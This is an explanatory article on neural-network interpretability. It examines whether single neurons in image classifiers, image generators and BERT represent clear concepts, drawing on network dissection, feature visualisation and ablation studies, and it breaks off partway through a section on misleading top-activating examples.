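# Neurons and features in neural networks: why a single neuron need not represent a clear concept

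## Neurons, patches and directions in an image network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer contains many neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds them up and passes on one number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs, but nobody specifies what the neurons in the middle layers should represent. Some of these neurons still match something a person can name, such as a tree or a window. For more than a decade, researchers in interpretability (the study of what trained networks compute internally) have tried to determine the extent of such matches.

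InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made pictures that strongly activate neuron 55 in one of its late layers, mixed4e. They started from random noise, computed how a small change to each pixel would change the activation, altered the pixels to increase it, and repeated the process. When they also penalised the pictures for resembling one another, they got cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, report that the same neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They concluded that it is not responding to some property that cats and cars share, such as a curve or gloss, because the pictures contain recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

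Neuron 55 might represent "cat or car", which fits the observations but would be an odd concept for a network to represent. Or perhaps the neuron represents nothing by itself, and one group of neurons represents "cat" while another represents "car", with neuron 55 belonging to both. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how active the other neurons in the layer are at the same time, so it helps to see how a layer represents an image.

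### The block of activations

These layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of detectors, each a small grid of weights, and applies every detector at every position in the image. The result is a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two dimensions for the position and one for the detector. VGG-16, another much-studied image classifier, has 512 detectors in its last convolutional layer. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that layer applies them on a grid of 14 by 14 positions, which produces 100,352 activations.

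Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture this block as a cube and compare the ways of cutting it. Hold the position fixed and one gets a column of 512 numbers, everything the layer has computed about one cell of the grid. That cell is a patch. The column is complete, which is also the trouble with it: at a dog's head, the ear, the snout and the fur are all in there together. (It also draws on more of the photograph than the cell itself, because each convolution takes in neighbouring positions and the layers compound.)

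Fixing the detector instead gives a 14 by 14 map of where that detector is active. Laid over the photograph, the map might show high activity on a Labrador's ears. Summing the map gives the detector's overall activity but loses the positions. A single cell of the block records the activity of one detector at one position. For a Labrador, it is useful to know that a floppy-ear detector contributed to the answer, and more useful to know which part of the image activated it. But nobody can read a hundred thousand cells, so Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues then grouped them by matrix factorisation, which approximates the whole block with a few recurring patterns.

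Researchers use the word "neuron" for different things. In the articles of 2017 and 2018, it means a detector at a single position, and the detector across all positions is a "channel". *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) calls the whole channel a "unit". By 2020, Olah and colleagues were using "neuron" for number 55, which is a channel. This last usage suits the question about cats and cars. A detector has the same weights at every position, so one that responds to whiskers in one corner of the photograph will respond to them in another, and there is no need to ask what it represents at each of the 196 positions separately. Here, "neuron" means one detector at all positions, and its activation at a patch is one number.

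### Directions, bases, concepts and features

The 512 activations at a patch are the coordinates of a point in a space of 512 dimensions, with one axis for each neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. Choose weights w₁ to w₅₁₂, and the strength of the direction at a patch with activations a₁ to a₅₁₂ is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂.

A direction that gives neuron 55 a weight of one and every other neuron a weight of zero is the same as neuron 55 alone. Single neurons account for only 512 of the unlimited number of possible directions. Other directions can be meaningful too. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics, the picture that most strongly activated the sum was a black-and-white mosaic.

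A basis is a set of directions chosen to describe the activations. The neuron basis has one direction for each neuron. A different set of 512 directions would carry the same information, as long as none is a combination of the others, much as one can give a location in a city by street and avenue or by latitude and longitude. Strictly, a basis has as many directions as the space has dimensions, but interpretability researchers use the word more loosely. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for learned sets with eight times as many directions as dimensions.

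A concept is an idea that a person can recognise and either name or point to. The definition includes pointing because many visual ideas have no name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines concepts more broadly, as reusable units of information that may have no human description. The narrower definition is more practical for image studies because somebody has to decide whether the concept is in the picture.

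A feature is a direction in the network's activations that a researcher proposes as a unit of what the network represents. Definitions vary. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns one number to each input, and add that in practice their features are directions and often single neurons. Barez and colleagues allow other geometric shapes, but require evidence that a feature's activation both predicts a concept and affects what the network does about it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and thought it too early to commit to any of them. When they treat features as directions, two features with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂ produce the activations x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Whether a given feature matches a concept, and whether it does so better than a neuron, are empirical questions.

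### Classifiers and generators

What it means for a neuron to "stand for" something also depends on whether the network takes in an image or generates one. A classifier starts with an image. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane", yet neuron 150 in the last convolutional layer came to respond to airplanes. When a photograph contains an airplane, the neuron becomes active, and later layers use its activation to classify the scene.

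An image generator works in the opposite direction, from numbers to a picture. The generators in these studies are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network learns to make images while a second learns to tell them from real photographs. After training, only the first is needed. Bau and colleagues examined one that turns a list of 512 random numbers into a picture of a kitchen through 15 convolutional layers. Neuron 381 is active where the finished picture has lamp shades. Its activity is part of the computation that draws them. It cannot be detecting them, because the picture does not exist yet at that stage.

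In a classifier, one can study both what activates a neuron and how its activity affects the answer. A generator's input is random numbers with nothing visible in them, so the meaning of a neuron has to come from the picture that the generator produces. If a neuron's activity map lines up with lamp shades, that is a good clue, but the neuron might only be active alongside lamp shades while other neurons produce them. To test this, one can treat the generator as two steps, r = h(z) and x = f(r), where z is the random input, r is the block of activations at some layer and x is the picture. One can then overwrite part of r after the first step and let the second step finish. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues say that a set of neurons causes an object if the object appears when they force those neurons on and disappears when they force them to zero. In a generator of church scenes, switching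 off 20 tree neurons removed more than half of the tree pixels. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the generator drew the part of the building behind it instead of leaving a hole.

Since f produces the picture from r alone, r must contain the information about every object in the picture. Bau and colleagues studied what form this information takes, and in particular whether an object depends on a few neurons and is insensitive to the rest. They found that objects tend to depend on several neurons. In one layer of a network that generates images of dining rooms, 31 of the 512 neurons matched tables or parts of tables.

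### Local and distributed codes

There are two simple ways to represent concepts with neurons. In a local code each concept has a neuron of its own. In a distributed code each concept is a pattern over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns. Suppose a layer has only three neurons and a patch may contain a cat, a car or a tree:

| In the patch | Local code | Distributed code |
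|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Tree | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

The second neuron of the distributed code is active for cats and for cars, like neuron 55 in InceptionV1. Anyone who studied it alone would find it baffling. Yet nothing about the code as a whole is unclear. Take the direction with weights ½, ½ and −½. For a cat its strength is ½ + ½ − 0 = 1. For a car it is 0 + ½ − ½ = 0, and for a tree ½ + 0 − ½ = 0. That direction picks out cats and nothing else. The weights (−½, ½, ½) do the same for cars, and (½, −½, ½) for trees. (The weights that pick out a cat differ from the pattern a cat produces, a distinction that is easy to lose when both go by the name of direction.)

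The distributed code becomes a local one if we use these three directions as its basis, so whether a code is local or distributed depends on the choice of basis. In course slides at the University of Toronto, the lecturer defines "distributed" as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of representation, such as concepts and neurons, and compares the word to "moving", which also means little until one says relative to what.

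A network might use a distributed code, though it is more awkward, partly because it has more capacity. If neurons are only on or off, three of them can distinguish three concepts in a local code, but in a distributed code they have seven patterns to assign, not counting the one in which all are off. Distributed patterns can become ambiguous when two things share a patch. With on-off neurons, a cat and a car together switch on all three, and so do a cat and a tree. If activations are graded and the patterns add, a cat and a car give (1, 2, 1), and we can still use the directions above to read off one cat, one car and no tree. This stops working in general once there are more concepts than neurons and their directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

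The distinction between local and distributed codes goes back to the connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart defined both codes and argued for the distributed one largely because it is efficient. For example, a local code can record the position of a dot on a plane by dividing the plane into small separate zones with one neuron for each, but its accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of neurons. A distributed code uses large, overlapping zones. As the dot moves in a straight line, the set of active neurons changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones make each neuron less specific, but the dot crosses more edges, so the neurons together can distinguish more positions. For something with k measurable properties and n zones of radius r, accuracy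 is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate for something with six properties, such as an edge in three-dimensional space described by its position and orientation.

They acknowledged that the scheme, which they called coarse coding, works only when few things are present at once. As a rule of thumb, a zone should be about as wide as the spacing between those things. They also conceded that a local code gives the theorist a "handle", one place to attach a name. But they valued a side effect of overlap. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the weights from the chimpanzee pattern, what it predicts about gorillas changes too, because the two patterns share many neurons.

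For concepts that do not lie along a scale, Hinton and colleagues proposed that each neuron should represent a set of items, so that the active neurons together identify the one item that belongs to all their sets. Neuron 55 might represent such a set, though a peculiar one. Hinton and colleagues advised choosing sets in which membership tells you something further about the item, as "ape" does. Cats and cars make a poor set by that standard, and efficiency in their sense does not explain why a trained network would group them.

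Their chapter appeared in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume collection associated with Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). Paul Smolensky also had a chapter in the collection, and forty years later Arora and colleagues cite him for the claim that a network's concepts need not line up with its individual neurons. As Barez and colleagues recount, Hinton showed in a separate 1986 paper that networks can learn distributed codes by themselves, but single neurons in his network still encoded interpretable properties of the concepts.

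Brain researchers had the same dispute about biological neurons. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described its two extremes as one concept per neuron and a fully distributed, "holographic" memory. The dispute was still active in 2010, when David Plaut and James McClelland published a reply to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had tried to revive the idea of the "grandmother cell", a single cell that stands for one particular person or thing.

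## Matching single neurons to visual patterns in classifiers and generators

Brain researchers settled part of their dispute by recording from one cell at a time. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel (1962) sorted cells in the cat's visual cortex by the patterns that made them fire. People who study image networks borrowed the idea, and their task is easier because they can record every neuron at once, show the network any number of pictures, and switch a neuron off to see what changes. By 2020 they had three ways to find a neuron's pattern. They could collect the images that activate it most, synthesise an image that activates it even more, or compare its activity with a labelled map of what is in each picture. The last method, called network dissection, produced most of the early evidence that single neurons match concepts.

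### Images that activate a neuron

The simplest method needs only a large collection of pictures. Researchers run them all through the network, record the neuron's highest activation in each, and look at the ten or twenty pictures with the highest values. Marking the region where the neuron was most active helps show what it responded to, since a photograph of a street contains many things. A generator takes no pictures as input, so researchers have it produce about 1,000 and keep those for which the neuron was most active.

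The pictures at the top of the list can be misleading, however. In their 2018 study of generators, Bau and colleagues had people describe the neurons of a network that generates images of living rooms. For one neuron, the top 20 pictures suggested "sofa", but over a sample of 1,000 pictures the neuron was mostly active on ceilings. Photographs also contain things that tend to occur together, so a few photographs may not show which of them activates the neuron.

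Synthesised images are meant to get around this problem. The method, feature visualisation, is the repeated adjustment of pixels that produced the cats, foxes and cars of neuron 55. If x is the picture and a(x) the neuron's activation, each step replaces x with

x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where the derivative gives the effect of each pixel on the activation and η is a small step size. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, trace the idea to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. In its plain form it tends to produce patterns that excite the neuron strongly but look like nothing to a person. Later researchers therefore shifted and rotated the picture at random between steps, so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up.

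Researchers had tuned most of the settings for these refinements on a single network, GoogLeNet. To compare nine networks fairly, Zimmermann and colleagues stopped each synthesis once the picture reached a set relative activation, and searched separately for the right strength of the penalty that keeps the pictures different from one another. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, they found no generally accepted method and made no synthesised images.

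With a generator, one can adjust the random input instead of the pixels, so the result still looks like a picture. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rosetta Neurons*, using several random starting points for neurons matched between a generator and a classifier. The pictures for one pair had the colour red in common, which ruled out the other plausible reading, "hat".

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much people learn about a neuron from such pictures, using 767 neurons and more than 1,900 participants recruited online. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two further photographs, one from each extreme, activates it more. With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthesised examples helped less in every network tested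 with both kinds, and other work (discussed in the next section) has questioned whether synthesised images are reliable at all.

The 80% also applies only to the images that activate a neuron most strongly. In two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthesised examples they were close to chance. So a person who can recognise what a neuron responds to most strongly may still have little idea how it responds to other images.

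### Network dissection, step by step

Both methods leave it to a person to look at pictures and think of a name, which is slow and hard to compare between networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They treated each neuron as if it were a program for marking one kind of thing in a picture, and scored it on how well it did:

1. Take a collection of images with labels for what is at each pixel. Theirs, called Broden, merged several existing datasets and covered objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and 11 colours. They tested each neuron against 1,197 concepts.
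2. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activity map to the size of the image, filling in the values between cells by interpolation. Mark the pixels where the result exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry its label, over all the images together.
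5. Give the neuron the label of the concept that matches best. If the score is above 4%, count the neuron as a detector of that concept.

The score in step 4 is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (positions where the neuron is active and the concept is present) ÷ (positions where at least one of these is true).

A perfect match scores 100%, and a neuron that is never active on the concept scores zero. Dividing by the union lowers the score when the neuron is active outside the concept or misses parts of it.

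Suppose there are 10,000 positions. A neuron is active at 100 of them, the top 1%, and the concept "tree" covers 300. If 36 positions are in both sets, the union is 100 + 300 − 36 = 364, and the IoU is 36/364, or about 10%. With the same areas, an overlap of 16 positions is enough to pass the 4% threshold, because 16/384 is 4.2%. The table also shows the overlap expected if the neuron were unrelated to trees and the best possible result.

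| Coinciding positions | Union | IoU | Share of the neuron's activity that is on trees | Share of tree area that the neuron covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (chance) | 397 | 0.8% | 3% | 1% |
| 16 | 384 | 4.2% | 16% | 5% |
| 36 | 364 | 9.9% | 36% | 12% |
| 100 (best possible) | 300 | 33.3% | 100% | 33% |

A neuron that only just passes is therefore active somewhere other than on a tree 84% of the time, and it misses 95% of the tree area. The overlap is still more than five times what chance would give, but "detector" here means something much weaker than it does in ordinary English. It means that the concept fits the neuron's strongest activity better than any other concept on the list, and noticeably better than chance.

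On the other hand, a low score can understate how well a neuron matches a concept. The threshold fixes how much area the neuron can mark, so the neuron in the example could be active only on trees and still not score above 33%. With a 1% threshold, no neuron could reach 4% for a concept that covers more than a quarter of all positions, however closely it followed the concept. The coarse grid can also lower the score, because each cell of a 14 by 14 map corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel photograph, which is too large to trace a branch accurately.

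Bau and colleagues chose the 4% bar for convenience. They report that other values changed the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks. If a neuron passed the bar for several concepts, they kept only the best match, so a neuron active on both horses and dogs would get a single label. A neuron that responds to something missing from the list gets no label for it. When they asked people to check the labels in AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted them most often in the last convolutional layer. People had found 194 of that layer's 256 neurons interpretable, and for these, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, largely because the list had few words for simple shapes and textures.

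The procedure changed in later studies, so the scores are not always comparable. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used the top 1% of activations and 1,825 concepts. They also replaced the human labels with a segmentation network, a program trained to mark what is where in a picture. This allowed them to dissect generators, whose pictures nobody has labelled. However, the network matches human labels only roughly, with an average IoU of 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. In the 2018 study of generators, Bau and colleagues set a separate threshold for each pair of neuron and concept, choosing the threshold at which the neuron's activity gave the most information about the concept. This helps to explain why the best neurons in that study scored so highly. One neuron in a generator of dining rooms reached 34% for tables of different colours, materials and shapes.

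### Airplanes and ski resorts in a scene classifier

In 2020, Bau and colleagues found that the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. More than one neuron matched some concepts, including "airplane" and "head". Two layers earlier, the neurons matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts, 25. This progression makes sense for a network that has to build up from pixels to scenes. The 2017 study found a similar progression in AlexNet, where colours and textures dominated the first two layers and objects and parts became more common in the last.

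Neuron 150, the airplane neuron, had an IoU of 9.0%, close to the first case in the worked example. The researchers then tested it on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, two of which are kinds of airplane. They labeled a picture "airplane" whenever the neuron's highest activation in it exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else) of 85.6%, compared with 50% for chance.

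The two numbers are compatible because they measure different things. To identify a photograph of an airplane, the neuron need only be active on part of the fuselage, whereas a high IoU would require its activity to cover the whole airplane. But even with 85.6% accuracy, using the neuron to detect airplanes would produce many false alarms. If the errors were split evenly between photographs with and without airplanes, the rule would wrongly flag about one in seven of those without. Since only two classes in a thousand show airplanes, false alarms would outnumber correct detections by more than 80 to one in a collection with equal numbers of photographs from each class. The neuron carries information about airplanes, but its activity alone is not enough to conclude that a picture contains one.

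A matching neuron might also be a by-product that the rest of the network does not use. To test this, Bau and colleagues removed neurons by forcing their output to zero, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training photographs, then tested removals on photographs held back from training. For recognizing ski resorts, the four most important neurons matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

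| Neurons left in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Without the 20 neurons, the network could hardly recognise ski resorts, but its accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only the 20 neurons, it still did well on ski resorts but was nearly useless for anything else, with an accuracy of 2.1%. The other scenes showed the same pattern. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

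This is good evidence that the network uses these neurons, and that it recognises a ski resort by things a person would also mention. It is weaker evidence about where the information is. The researchers did not retrain the network after each removal, so the experiment identifies the neurons that the later layers already relied on. The other 492 might still contain enough information to recognise a ski resort if the later layers learned to use it. The result also concerns a group of neurons. No single neuron stood for "ski resort", and even the four best together accounted for only about half of the network's advantage over guessing.

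Neurons that were among the four most important for many kinds of scene tended to match a concept better than neurons that were important for one kind or none. Bau and colleagues also examined adversarial attacks, which are imperceptible changes to a photograph that make the network give a wrong answer. When an attack changed the network's answer from "ski resort" to "bedroom", activity fell in the neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked photographs, the neurons whose activity changed most were those most important for the true and the false answer.

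### Trees and doors in image generators

A generator can be dissected in the same way, except that the neuron's activity is compared with the picture the network produces. In the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found neurons for the greatest variety of objects and parts in the fifth of 15 layers, whereas in the classifier they were near the end. That layer had 19 neurons for objects, 41 for parts, six for colours and one for a material. In the first layer of a living-room generator, only two neurons had any clear relation to an object, and both tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many neurons for objects and their parts, while from layer 10 onwards the neurons matched materials, edges and colours. A generator starts from random numbers and ends with pixels, so it makes sense that whole objects are easiest to find somewhere in between.

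The labels held up fairly well when people checked them. Bau and colleagues collected several descriptions of each of the 512 neurons in one layer of the living-room generator. At least half of the descriptions used the same word for only 201 neurons (39%). Dissection gave 154 of these a confident label, and a majority of raters accepted the label for 149. Many of the 47 without a confident label responded to things the segmentation program had no word for, such as the white bars at the top and bottom of a letterboxed picture.

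Experiments in which researchers changed the neurons drew more attention than the labels. In the church generator, they switched off the 20 fourth-layer neurons with the highest IoU with trees. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 pictures, leaving fewer and smaller trees. Almost half of the tree area remained, so other neurons must have been contributing to it.

The neurons that match an object best are not necessarily the ones that do most to draw it. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues therefore also searched for sets of neurons by their effect. They turned their on-and-off test into a number, the average causal effect of a set U on a kind of object c:

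δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)],

where x_on is the picture with the neurons in U forced to a high value, x_off is the picture with the same neurons at zero, s measures how much of c the picture contains, and E is the average over many pictures and positions. Trying every set of 20 out of 512 neurons is impossible. Instead they gave each neuron a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly to force it, and adjusted all the weights together to increase δ, with a penalty that kept them small. At the end they kept the 20 neurons with the largest weights.

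Sets of this kind removed most people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are hard to remove when they were not optional in the training pictures, since conference rooms need chairs and building codes require windows in bedrooms. Alternatively, the generator may simply represent chairs with many more than 20 neurons.

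Bau and colleagues also tried adding objects. They took the 20 neurons that best matched doors in the church generator and forced them on at one place in the picture. On a building, a door appeared in a size and style that suited the wall around it. This worked especially well where there was already a window. In a tree or in the sky, a door almost never appeared. In the 2018 study, they had followed the change through the later layers and found that it grew up to layer 12, but less around trees and sky than around buildings. Whether a door appears therefore depends on both the door neurons and the information other neurons carry about the surroundings. "Door neuron" is a fair name for a neuron that contributes to doors, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the neuron is sufficient to produce one.

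The same technique could repair pictures. In about ten minutes, people looked through the top images for each neuron in one layer and picked 20 neurons associated with visible flaws. Bau and colleagues switched these off and compared the results with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. The distance fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random neurons left it at 43.17, so the improvement probably didn't come just from having fewer active neurons. In another application, users could paint concepts into a picture, such as a dome onto a church, with each concept controlling 20 neurons.

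All of these edits used groups, and both studies settled on sets of 20 out of 512. The search for causal sets went further and gave each neuron its own weight, which brings it close to the directions of the previous section. The work that made single neurons famous thus already relied on combinations of them whenever it had to change a picture. (*Network Dissection* had a separate argument for single neurons, from an experiment in which the researchers rotated the axes of a layer. A later section describes it.)

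### What later work found in newer networks

The dissection studies covered convolutional classifiers and GANs, the leading image networks of their time. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and can combine information from all of them starting in the first layer. Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it, often guided by a text prompt.

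In 2017, Bau and colleagues found more distinct concepts in the last layer of deeper networks, which gave some reason to hope that progress would make neurons clearer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768 also produced many more detectors, but going on to 1,024 or 2,048 added few distinct concepts. However, batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, considerably reduced the number of matches.

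Zimmermann and colleagues' test of people's predictions did not support this hope. Their nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million, and included some trained on 400 million images. None of the others had clearer neurons than GoogLeNet, and the neurons in ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were slightly less clear. This is compatible with the 2017 result because the two studies measured different things. Dissection counted how many different concepts had at least one matching neuron, and that number can rise in a large layer even if the typical neuron is no clearer. Zimmermann and colleagues drew neurons at random from many layers, so they measured how clear the typical neuron was.

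The order in which concepts appear has held up better. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled the neurons of four vision transformers that differed only in their training. They found the familiar sequence, even though a transformer can combine distant parts of an image from the start and so could in principle represent objects early. Colours dominated the first layer, textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated towards the end. More neurons shared the same label in early layers. In the first layer of one network, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas in late layers a label usually appeared only once or twice.

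For this, Dorszewski and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect, a successor to network dissection that needs no pixel labels. It uses CLIP, a model trained to judge how well a piece of text fits an image, to find which of 20,000 words best fits the images on which a neuron is most active. Not every neuron has a good label, so they kept only those that scored above the average for their layer, about 310 to 330 of the 768 in each layer. A cut-off at the average will always keep something like half the neurons, so these counts don't show how many are interpretable. An earlier user study of the method, which they cite, gives a better indication. In that study, 55 to 80% of the descriptions were judged fitting, and no simple label was found for 20 to 30% of neurons.

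Labels can also depend on which test images one happens to use. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this by resampling. They drew 100 new sets of test images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and ran the labelling method again on each. Then they counted how often a neuron received its most frequent label:

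| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |

On the vision transformer, dissection gave nearly the same label every time. On ConvNeXt, even the most frequent label appeared in fewer than half of the runs, and it took about seven labels to cover 90% of them. Several concepts matching a neuron about equally badly would produce this pattern, but the experiment cannot distinguish that from other causes. Yan and colleagues also showed that the uncertainty in an IoU score shrinks only with the square root of the number of test images in which the neuron is active or the concept is present. A label for a rare concept can therefore be uncertain even with a large test set. A stable label can still describe the neuron poorly, since the same mediocre match may score highest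 every time.

Another line of work looks for neurons that recur in different networks, without using a list of concepts. In a 2023 study, Dravid and colleagues compared five classifiers and other recognition networks with GANs. They ran the same generated pictures through both kinds of network and correlated the activity maps of every pair of neurons. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. This typically yielded about 50 concepts for a given set of networks and pictures. Some were easy to name, such as a person's hand or a fish, but others were contours or shading, for which dissection would have had no label. Networks with such different tasks arrived at similar neurons, which suggests that at least these neurons reflect something in the pictures rather than an accident of training.

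Such shared neurons may also explain why larger networks are not clearer on average. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched recognition networks of up to 5 billion parameters with diffusion models of similar size. The number of shared neurons followed a power law,

number shared = c · Nᵅ,

where N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many neurons, a network would have only three to five times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls. Untrained networks showed no such trend. The researchers then had a language model, GPT-5.4, look at the 20 most active images for samples of neurons and judge whether they showed a single coherent feature. As the networks grew, this became more common among the shared neurons and less common among the rest. The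 judgements are only a proxy for clarity, as Dravid and colleagues acknowledge. But if the pattern is right, a person who picks neurons at random from a large network will mostly get unclear ones, even though the network contains more clear neurons than a small one does.

In diffusion models, researchers have mainly looked for neurons in order to change what the model draws, and they don't always use "neuron" in the same sense. The "concept neurons" that *Cones* (2023) finds for a given subject are individual parameters in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, not neurons in the sense used here. *ConceptPrune* (2024) reports that the neurons behind a concept span less than 3% of the weights under consideration and that removing them erases the concept. However, erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, also erased a few related breeds. According to *Continual Personalization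 for Diffusion Models* (2025), the neurons selected for different prompts overlap so much that one has to subtract a general set, common to many prompts, to find those specific to a concept.

The clearest single-neuron results for diffusion models concern memorised training images, which a model reproduces when given the right prompt. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced the memorisation of several prompts about people to one neuron, neuron 25 in the first layer that brings in the text. Two neurons in a later layer accounted for a template that the model repeated for prompts about iPhone cases, and switching both off made the pictures more varied. But for the most strongly memorised prompts, the memory was spread over many neurons in several layers.

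## What a label on a neuron does not establish

Names such as "airplane neuron" and "tree neuron" stand for more than one claim. Someone who says that a neuron represents trees may mean any of the following:

1. When the neuron is active, there is usually a tree.
2. When there is a tree, the neuron is usually active.
3. The network uses the neuron's activity to recognise or draw trees.
4. No other description, such as "leaves" or "plants", fits the neuron as well.

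A neuron can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. One that is active only on palm trees responds only to trees, but not to all of them. One that is active on all plants responds to every tree, but also to other things. A neuron could also be active on all trees and nothing else while the later layers give its output no weight. Most evidence for a label bears on only one or two of the conditions, and the usual test of each can mislead. Several of the stricter tests come from work on language models, which take text as input instead of images.

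### Activity on things other than the concept

The usual evidence that a neuron is active mostly on one concept is a list of the ten or twenty inputs that activate it most. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into 768 numbers in its final layer. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) treated each number as a neuron and collected the sentences that activated it most from several sources. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described dated events, such as an air battle in September 1940. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have confidently chosen a label that failed on the other two.

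Other neurons showed the same problem as neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew 25 neurons at random and looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

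"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end differ from one dataset to another. Finally, some people see patterns more readily than others. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

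*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gave no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true rates for neurons and random directions could easily differ by 20 percentage points either way. BERT's neurons could therefore still be more meaningful than random directions. The result does show that a convincing pattern in the top ten is easy to find and proves little.

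Some patterns carried over between sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one band to the next. This was true of 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one source, but only 1.9% in all four. Both results are far above chance, which would give 1.7% in a single source and almost none in all four.

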